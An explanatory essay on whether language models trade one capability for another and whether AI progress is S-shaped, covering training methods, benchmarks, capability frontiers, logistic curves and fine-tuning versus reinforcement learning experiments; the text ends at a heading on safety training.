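# Do language models trade one capability for another, and is AI progress an S-curve?

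## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage of writing. The same skill lets it answer questions, write software and work through tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers release new versions every few months, usually with a table of test results. Google's table for Gemini 3 showed the model leading on nineteen tests, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

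Sceptics doubt that such tables show lasting general improvement, for two reasons. The trade-off claim is that, once the basic training techniques near their limits, improving one capability makes another worse, so new versions differ from old ones more than they improve on them. The flattening claim is that general progress follows an S-shaped curve and will level off. The two are easily confused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "screwed up" the writing of its model GPT-5.2 while it concentrated on reasoning and coding. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* cited this apparent trade-off as an example of a plateau.

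Three questions need separate answers. Does improving one capability make another worse? How could anyone tell whether two versions of a model differ when tests cover only what somebody thought to test? And how would forecasts change if general improvement did flatten?

### How developers make a language model

A model is a network of simple processing units, with numbers called weights that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a series of stages, the largest of which is pre-training. In this stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the model predicts the next piece of text badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base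 model with broad but unrefined abilities.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that code runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so their choice of tests also shapes the model they release.

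A developer can also let the finished model use more computation while it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before replying, which makes them much better at hard problems in mathematics and programming. Longer thinking does not change the model's weights, so it cannot overwrite skills stored in them. Training a model to think well at length does change the weights, so it could weaken other skills.

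Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from computation when the model is used, although larger pre-training runs still help. The phrase "basic training techniques" in the trade-off claim therefore covers several methods, and one may be near its limit while another is not.

### What a test score can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, under the standard procedure, which removes the model's reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep that reasoning, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy,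 cyber skills improve*. A gap of that size between two versions of a model could therefore come entirely from the test conditions.

Benchmarks also miss some differences between models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed benchmark summarises behaviour along dimensions its makers chose in advance, and that many tests of behaviour look only at a one-word answer. Two models can both answer "yes" and then hedge, justify and elaborate differently. Model diffing means searching for differences between two models without a list of expected ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends one such method as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns", to be followed by rigorous validation.

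A version regression occurs when a new version of a model does worse on a task than its predecessor. It is a trade-off only if the change that improved one capability also caused the loss in the other. A new release combines many changes, so the loss may come from one unrelated to the gain, or from developers not having time to work on the skill that declined. Comparing the two versions' scores is not enough to identify the cause.

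### The capability frontier

The capability frontier is the best combinations of capabilities that models can achieve with a given budget and set of techniques. A model on the frontier can improve in one capability only by getting worse in another.

Suppose coding and writing are each scored from 0 to 100, and that with today's methods and a fixed budget, the best pairs of scores any developer can reach are those whose squares add up to 10,000. On a chart with coding along the bottom and writing up the side, these pairs form a quarter circle. A model with 60 in coding and 80 in writing lies on the curve, as does one with 80 and 60. A model with 50 in each lies inside it, because its developer could have achieved higher scores in both with the same budget. We can use these invented numbers to distinguish the different things that can happen when a new version replaces an old one.

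| Old version (coding, writing) | New version (coding, writing) | Position relative to the old frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 | 80, 60 | Moves along it |
| 60, 80 | 80, 80 | Pushes beyond it, with no loss |
| 60, 80 | 90, 70 | Pushes beyond it, with a loss in writing |
| 50, 50 | 60, 80 | Rises from inside and arrives on it |
| 50, 50 | 70, 45 | Stays inside, with a loss in writing |

Writing gets worse in three of these cases, but only the move from 60 and 80 to 80 and 60 fits the trade-off claim. In the move from 50 and 50 to 70 and 45, training for code may well have damaged the writing, which would make the loss a trade-off. But the loss was avoidable, because the frontier allowed a writing score of about 71 at a coding score of 70. A model can also improve in both skills without the frontier moving, as in the move from 50 and 50 to 60 and 80.

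In practice nobody can draw the curve. Outsiders see the released models, which are points on the chart, and have to infer from them where the curve lies. The curve also usually shifts from one release to the next, because budgets and methods change.

The word "frontier" has two other common uses. A frontier model is one of the most advanced models of its day, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model in that sense. "Frontier" can also mean the best performance available at each cost. The same announcement reports that GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, and both models could lie on that frontier. A buyer choosing between them exchanges money for performance, whereas a developer on the capability frontier exchanges one skill for another.

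### The S-shaped curve

A sigmoid curve starts out almost exponential, multiplying by nearly the same factor in each period. Its growth per unit of time peaks at the inflection point and then falls, and the curve levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay against careless appeals to such curves, gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as a classic example. New infections multiply while nearly everyone is susceptible and dwindle when few people are left to infect.

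The standard sigmoid is the logistic function:

h(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here h(t) is the level of some measure at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the rate and t0 is the inflection point. At t0 the exponential term equals 1, so the level is K/2. Growth per unit of time is r × h × (1 - h/K). While h is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is roughly proportional to h, so the level rises almost exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. As h approaches K, the bracket and growth both shrink towards zero.

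The early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling. Take a curve with a ceiling K of 100 and a growth rate r of 1 per year. Four years before its inflection point the level is 1.8, and a year later it is 4.7. A second curve with the same growth rate, a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point 2.3 years later has levels of 1.8 and 5.0 at those same times. With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell the two apart at this stage. Yet when the first curve reaches its inflection point, at a level of 50, the second has reached 91 and still has most of its growth ahead. So we can't work out when exponential growth will end just from knowing that it must.

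A ceiling also applies to a particular process, and another process may replace that one. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes the history of airspeed records as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limit and the next replaced it. Records finally levelled off at about 3,500 km/h when no government or company wanted to pay for a successor.

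### Measures of general progress

A plateau is a lasting period in which a stated measure of capability stops rising or nearly does. Anyone who claims a plateau has to name the measure, because some measures flatten even if models keep improving. No score can pass 100%, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes benchmark scores as generally following a roughly S-shaped path over time. Two broader measures matter more for the claim that progress is flattening.

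A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, not how long the model can work on its own.

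The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The estimate uses the logistic function, but the input is the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty instead of time. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

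Neither measure is capped at 100%, but both need tasks hard enough to separate the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) put the error bars on time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models, so a horizon 20% longer than a predecessor's is weak evidence of progress.

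"Flattening" on such a scale can mean that the horizon has stopped doubling or that it is gaining fewer hours per period. If a horizon grows from 2 hours to 4 and 8, then to 12 and 16, it has stopped doubling, but its gain of 4 hours per period is as large as it has ever been. A logistic curve looks roughly like this near its inflection point, with half the total increase still to come. METR fits an exponential to its data, a choice that other analysts dispute.

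A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding about half the time on each. Another model could have the same horizon and fail on different tasks.

A single number for a model's capability is defensible only because most benchmark scores rise and fall together across models. The statistical dimension they share is called the general factor, and Epoch AI found that it accounts for about half of the variation in the scores behind its index.

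### Why the two claims are separate

Trade-offs can accompany fast growth. The developer whose model fell from 80 to 70 in writing but rose from 60 to 90 in the other capability still pushed past the old frontier. A run of such releases would frustrate people who use the model to write, while the time horizon and the ECI might climb as steeply as before.

Progress can plateau without any capability getting worse. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with airliners, which still largely resemble the Boeing 747 of the 1960s. Engineers could build faster aircraft, but the hours saved did not justify the expense and the noise. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model grows about fivefold each year, and asks when the improvement will stop being worth it. If developers stopped for that reason, models would keep the capabilities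 they had. A shortage of data or energy, which Bengio and colleagues name as a possible cause of a slowdown before 2030, would have the same effect.

The two claims coincide if the frontier has stopped moving and current models already lie on it, because any gain in one capability then requires a loss in another. If models still lie inside the frontier, developers can keep improving every capability for a while, even with the same methods and budget. A larger budget can also move the frontier without any new idea.

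A weaker view resembles the trade-off claim. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes current progress as piecemeal and laborious. Epoch AI's essay on the general factor considers an extreme version, in which abilities are unrelated and developers must improve each with its own data and effort. A gain in coding would then neither help nor harm writing. Scores would keep rising across the board while investment lasted, and flatten together when it ran out.

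## Theory: why one capability might cost another

There are four plausible mechanisms by which a gain in one skill could cause a loss in another. A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Training for one task can change weights that another task depends on. Rewarding one behaviour can discourage another. Developers have limited data, computing power and staff. Each mechanism would cause different losses and require different remedies.

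### Limited storage

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying a founding year among about 500 possibilities takes roughly nine bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits a model can store by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They chose the birth dates, universities and employers at random, so a model could learn them only by storing them. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which is more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

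The figure depends on the set-up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on another family of small models and measured about 0.8. So nobody can say how many bits a commercial model holds, but in all three experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

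Training data far exceed that capacity, so some of what they contain gets left out. Morris and colleagues mention a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and learned from about 7,000 gigabytes of text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare learning to packing a knapsack, with space going to whatever reduces the overall prediction error most per unit of capacity. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the mixture, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped. At 20%, the model had still learned almost none of them after about 3,000 exposures to each. A similar threshold appeared when the task was to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not confined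 to facts.

If a developer increases code's share of the training data without enlarging the model, rare knowledge could therefore disappear abruptly. But some of these losses are avoidable. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the models' capacity for useful knowledge fell 20-fold. When they put a marker at the start of each useful passage, the drop was only twofold in models of the same size.

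Limited storage probably constrains facts more than skills. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but that an arbitrary fact always takes up the same capacity. Li tested 100 openly available models on obscure facts. Among models of a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points per month of later release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points per month if factual knowledge compressed as quickly as reasoning. This is a single-author preprint, and the test may underestimate what a model knows if it was trained to decline questions it is unsure about. If Li is right, a small new model can reason better than a large old one but still know fewer facts.

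Limited capacity can also help a model generalise. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace them with reusable general patterns.

### Conflicting updates

For each task there is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that task would respond to a small increase in each weight. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, so that the error falls. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two tasks and training takes a step of size η for the first task, the error on the second changes by approximately

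change in error on task 2 ≈ -η × (g₁ · g₂)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) says that two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a step that helps one task would hurt the other.

In a model with only two weights, the gradients might be (3, 1) for coding and (-1, 2) for writing. They conflict because their inner product is -3 + 2 = -1. A coding step of size 0.01 lowers the coding error by 0.1 and raises the writing error by 0.01. But a step of the same size against the direction (1, 3) lowers the coding error by 0.06 and the writing error by 0.05, so conflicting gradients don't by themselves force a trade-off. Every small step that helps one task hurts the other only when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.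 In terms of training error, a model on the capability frontier is in that position, but a model can also get stuck there before it reaches the frontier.

Tasks also have to share weights to conflict. The method in *CAMFT* (2026) gives a weight a high conflict score only if several tasks rely on it and would change it in different directions. According to *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026), training all the weights of a large model leaves many ways to satisfy several tasks at once. Conflicts are more frequent and severe with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA experiments may therefore exaggerate the trade-offs that a developer training all the weights would face.

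The interference between tasks also depends on the type of training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses it in supervised fine-tuning and in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the possible interference grows with the size of the gradients. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the group's average. These scores add up to zero, so the part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out, and only the differences between answers can interfere with another task.

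Zhu and colleagues checked this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The overall change in the weights was over 200 times as large with fine-tuning as with reinforcement learning. The changes that reinforcement learning made for different tasks were almost at right angles to each other, so they should neither help nor harm each other. But reinforcement learning on one task slightly improved the average score on the others, so the theory explains the absence of damage better than it explains the gains.

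The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) studies a drastically simplified model that learns linear relationships. In this model, fine-tuning changes the pre-trained solution only in the directions that the new examples cover. A small set of examples that are hard for the model works best, because it fills a gap in what the model learned in pre-training. A large set that also covers familiar ground can overwrite what pre-training got right. The paper's version of reinforcement learning is much simpler than the real thing, so the result is a better guide to fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning.

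### Rewards that favour one behaviour

A model can also get worse at something without losing the knowledge it needs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make up plausible falsehoods partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A guess might be right, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

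Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores *a*. A model with probability *p* of being right has a higher expected score if it answers whenever *p* is greater than *a*. If *a* is zero, any guess that might be right is worth making. Suppose the model is certain to be right on 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance on each of the rest. If it always guesses, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If *a* is 0.3 instead, it should abstain on the 40 uncertain questions, which leaves 60 right and none wrong. Accuracy falls by about ten points and the false answers disappear, although the model's chance of being right on each question, if it answers, is the same as before.

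*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with such a reward. Moderate values of *a* lowered the number of wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. Developers may also unintentionally create the opposite incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a reward based on their ratings has the same bias.

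Learning more eases this trade-off. If the model in the example learned the answers to 20 of the 40 uncertain questions, it could get 80 right and none wrong, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than it had before.

### A theorem about false output and breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves mathematically that a model's ability to avoid all false output can conflict with its ability to produce everything that is valid.

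In their setting, a language is an infinite set of valid strings of text, and anything outside it counts as a hallucination. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which, K, is the true one. It sees random samples from K and has to produce new strings. There are two requirements:

- **Consistency:** as the number of samples grows, the probability that the model can output anything outside K, or merely repeat a sample, falls to zero.
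- **Breadth:** as the number of samples grows, the probability that the model can output every string in K that it has not yet seen rises to one.

By the theorem, no learner in a very broad class can meet both requirements if the list of candidates is not "identifiable in the limit". A list is identifiable if some procedure, shown more and more strings from K, eventually settles on the right candidate, which no procedure can do for most interesting lists.

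An example with sets of integers shows the difficulty. One candidate for K is the set of all integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some starting point upwards. Suppose the learner sees 8, -3 and 12. It can safely output any other number above -3, since every candidate that fits the samples contains those numbers. This cautious policy covers all of K if K starts at -3, but if K is the set of all integers, it always misses the infinitely many numbers below the smallest sample so far. To achieve breadth in that case, the learner must eventually output some of those lower numbers. But any finite set of samples also fits the candidate that starts at the smallest sample, and if that candidate is K, all the lower numbers are outside K.

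The proof is by contradiction. If a model had both properties, the strings it could output would eventually match K, apart from the samples. Someone could then test strings against the model to identify K from the list of candidates, which is impossible for the lists in question. The argument requires a way to decide whether the model could ever output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with finite computation per token, which includes today's language models. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) later proved the result without this requirement. They also showed that letting the model miss a finite number of strings does not help much.

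If a learner has to cover only a share of the language K, it can always stop making errors and still cover half of K, counted along a fixed ordering of its strings. Kleinberg and Wei proved this in earlier work, which they recall in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). Half is the best possible guarantee, because the samples may use up the other half. If the samples come from only part of K, the guarantee shrinks to half of that part's share, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). But Kleinberg and Wei's 2026 paper also proves that, for some lists, every error-free learner must leave arbitrarily large regions of K thinly covered, and an average over all of K can hide these gaps.

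How much breadth a learner gains by making more errors depends on the collection of languages. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allowed the learner to keep making errors at a limited rate, and constructed collections for which no amount of extra error gives more breadth.

A learner that also sees examples labelled as invalid can achieve both consistency and breadth for any list of candidates. In the example with integers, one reliable report that -4 is false would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as an argument for human feedback in post-training.

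The theorem only weakly supports the general trade-off claim. It concerns a learner with unlimited samples and storage, so it applies equally to early and late models and gives no reason to expect the conflict to worsen as techniques mature. It also has no bearing on whether better coding harms writing.

### Limited budgets

The last mechanism is organisational, since developers choose which skills to concentrate on. Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2's poor writing, that OpenAI had concentrated on other skills, fits this mechanism well. A toy model with invented numbers shows how such choices interact with growth.

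A developer has a budget C of data, computing power and staff time, and spends a share s of it on writing and the rest on coding. Each skill's score depends only on the effort spent on it:

score = 1 - exp(-effort)

More effort always raises the score, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 1. The developer builds each version from scratch, so writing gets worse in the new version only if the effort spent on it falls (s'C' < sC, where primes mark the new version). In the table, the developer first splits effort evenly and then cuts writing's share to 30%.

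| Budget | Share for writing | Writing score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.451 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.593 | 0.878 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.699 | 0.939 |

With a budget of 4, both skills improve, so users have no reason to suspect that writing has lost priority. The same decision produces a version regression with a budget of 3, and the break-even budget is 3.33. If budgets grow fivefold between versions, writing's share can fall from 50% to 10% before its score drops. If they grow by half, it can fall only to about 33%.

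Fast budget growth can therefore hide a change in priorities that slower growth can expose. Neither skill in the table has hit a ceiling. Slower budget growth alone can cause a run of regressions, which might be mistaken for proof that the techniques are exhausted.

This argument depends on the assumption that each version is trained from scratch. If the developer builds on the previous model instead, neglecting writing does not by itself make the model worse at it, and a decline would have to come from one of the other mechanisms.

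### Why skills also improve together

The toy model leaves out any benefit that work on one skill has for another. Coding and writing both require a model to follow instructions and keep track of a long text, so some of the effort spent on coding should help writing. Suppose each unit of coding effort counts as k units of writing effort. If k is 0.2, the writing score rises from 0.699 to 0.733 when the budget grows from 2, split evenly, to 3, with 30% for writing. Any k above about 0.09 is enough to prevent a decline. If the budget stays at 2 and writing's share still falls to 30%, the writing score declines unless k reaches 1, so a modest spillover protects a neglected skill only while the budget grows.

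The size of k is still an open question. It would be close to zero if abilities were entirely unrelated (what Epoch AI calls a "contingent" world) and large if a single underlying ability raised every score (a "deep" world).

Larger models weaken the first two mechanisms because they have more storage and more room for tasks to use different weights. Developers can also separate tasks on purpose. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a version with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage capacity, although it used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a model on different tasks, then merged the changes. The merged model matched the results of training on each task alone.

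A company can avoid some trade-offs by offering more than one model. It can offer a coding model beside a general one, as OpenAI has done with its Codex series, or keep an older model available for people who prefer its prose. The trade-off then applies to each model but not to the whole product, though the company has to maintain several models and send each request to the right one.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

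The four mechanisms leave different traces.

| Mechanism | Typical loss | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited storage | Rarely seen facts and skills, often abruptly when the model shrinks or the data mixture changes | A larger model; at the same size, restoring the lost material pushes something else out |
| Conflicting updates | Skills that share weights with the new one, soon after training on it | Mixing old tasks into the new training, or giving tasks separate weights |
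| Rewards | The behaviour that the reward discourages, while its opposite becomes more common | A different reward, or sometimes just an instruction, with no new knowledge |
| Limited budgets | Whatever the developer neglected, related to the improved skill or not | More effort on the neglected skill, without damage to the improved one |

Outsiders can check some of this by instructing a model to abstain when unsure, or by comparing large and small models from the same family. They usually can't see the data mixture, the rewards or the training budget, so experiments that change one part of the training at a time are especially valuable. The most informative experiment is to try to restore the lost skill. If a developer can do that with the same training budget and model size, and without weakening the new skill, the model was inside the capability frontier and the loss was avoidable.

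## Controlled experiments: training one skill and testing the others

Researchers can run such experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. They test a model on many skills, train it on one of them and then repeat the tests. If θ₀ stands for the weights before training and θ for the weights afterwards, the side effect on another skill B is

change in B = score on B with θ - score on B with θ₀

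*SAVeR²* (2026) uses this subtraction to define the "safety tax", the reasoning ability that a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. The two sets of weights differ only because of that training, so the training must have caused any change too large to be chance. Comparisons between commercial releases can't establish cause.

The experiment is more informative if researchers train two copies of the same model on the same problems by different methods. If both copies learn the new task equally well but only one loses an old skill, then learning the task did not require losing that skill.

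### Tool use and school mathematics

An assistant that books flights or orders food does so by sending function calls to other software. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied a common error in which a model picks the right function but fills in the details in English, although the user wrote in Spanish. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on Spanish requests. Supervised fine-tuning on correct calls raised the share of completely correct calls from 32.3% to 67.4%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded details in the right language, raised it from 32.3% to 55.3%.

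The side effects appeared on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. In English, the model scored 70.8% before training, 62.2% after fine-tuning and 70.4% after GRPO. It scored 65.6% after brief fine-tuning followed by GRPO, so reinforcement learning did not undo the damage from fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' theory of conflicting updates predicts this pattern.

But fine-tuning gained 35 points on the new task, while GRPO gained 23. If losses grew in proportion to gains, GRPO should have lost about 5.6 points in English mathematics, but it lost only 0.4. That suggests a real difference between the methods, unless the last few points of progress on the new task cause most of the loss. Chauhan and colleagues also report a score of 66.9% for GRPO under what looks like the same set-up, so it is unclear how much the gains differed.

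The loss also varied by language. The fine-tuned model's score fell by 4.8 points in Japanese and 2 in French but rose slightly in Spanish and Bengali, and its average over five languages fell by only 2.5 points. MGSM has 250 questions in each language, so chance alone can move a score by several points. Chauhan and colleagues describe the result as a notable loss in English, not a broad decline in reasoning.

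### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet been post-trained into an assistant, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a larger model write out its reasoning and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. They tested each model on four benchmarks in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

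| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

Here the gains in mathematics are close enough for a fair comparison. Fine-tuning cut the last group's average by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. Fine-tuning also lowered the coding score from 29.7 to 21.9, a loss that the averages do not show. Most of its gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning improved the scores on all twelve benchmarks, so narrow training does not have to reduce any ability that these benchmarks measure.

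Some of these scores probably reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. HaluEval is a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up facts, so guessing should score about 50%. The model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuned model rarely answered in the format that the marking accepted. Huan and colleagues also asked the models to write an email to a boss, with a title in double angle brackets. The fine-tuned model filled its output with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if working on a mathematics problem. It may still have known how to write the email. The gains from reinforcement learning need the same caution, because a base model can score higher simply by learning to answer in the expected format.

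Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared over 20 released reasoning models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the experiment but can't replace it.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at which skills change, dividing reasoning into calculation, enumeration (listing every possible case), simulation (following a process step by step), recall of facts and the detection of errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning stayed balanced across these skills. Fine-tuned models often improved sharply in calculation or error detection but fell below the original model in simulation and enumeration. Huan is also an author and the experiments use similarly trained Qwen3 models, so this is not an independent replication. Under either method, training on mathematics transferred only weakly to tasks outside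 reasoning, a less favourable result for reinforcement learning than the earlier study's.

### Losses from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can still damage behaviour that the reward does not cover. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning than GRPO. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers, so that reply received no reward, the same as a wrong answer.

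All four models then refused unanswerable problems less often. On one set of these problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. This drop is expected when the reward gives no credit for refusing.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, made by removing a key fact from ordinary problems or making it vague, and rewarded refusals on those. With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable problems instead of 8%. Its score stayed at 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but fell from 90% to 85% on school problems and from 57% to 50% on another competition set. Two of the other models recovered about as well. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture.

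So the remedy removed most of the loss but slightly reduced accuracy. Flawed training data may explain part of that reduction. The researchers checked a sample of the unanswerable problems by hand and judged only 87% correct, so training may sometimes have rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could solve. When unanswerable problems made up half the mixture, accuracy fell by about 10 points in two of the models. But the unanswerable problems replaced ordinary ones, so those models also had only half as much practice at solving problems.

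The benefit is also uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable questions in a test of general knowledge, but this doesn't establish that the skill transferred from mathematics. The answerable tests were all in mathematics, so a model that had learned to refuse every question about facts would have done just as well.

The ability to follow instructions about the form of an answer declines in a similar way. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra instructions, such as to avoid commas or to end with a set phrase. They trained four Qwen models on mathematics and counted the prompts on which a model followed every instruction, whether or not it solved the problem.

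The general model with 7 billion parameters followed all the instructions on 67 of the 420 prompts before training, 33 after supervised fine-tuning and 44 after reinforcement learning. Its average mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 23.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 28.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was better on both measures, but the model still followed all the instructions on about a third fewer prompts than before training. The other three models did so on 2 to 9 fewer prompts out of 420 after the different kinds of mathematics training, and chance could explain some of those drops. All four models followed few instructions before training, which limited how far their scores could fall.

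Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning pushes the instruction too far back in the text. To test this, they trained a small reasoning model with different limits on response length and gave no reward for unfinished responses.

| Longest response in training | All instructions followed (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0 | 28.7 |
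| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

The losses at 8,000 tokens were avoidable with the same model and data, because a limit of 4,000 tokens produced a better model on both tests. It gained nearly four points in mathematics over the original model and lost only one prompt on the other test. Fu and colleagues read the results as a persistent trade-off, which does fit the limit of 1,000 tokens.

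In another experiment, the researchers repeated the instructions at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, without changing its weights. The model then followed all the instructions on 59% of prompts, up from 44%, so it clearly had not lost the ability to follow them. But its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70% to 64%, which shows that meeting one demand can also make a model worse at another while it is answering, even if training has damaged neither skill.

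### Safety training and the alignment tax

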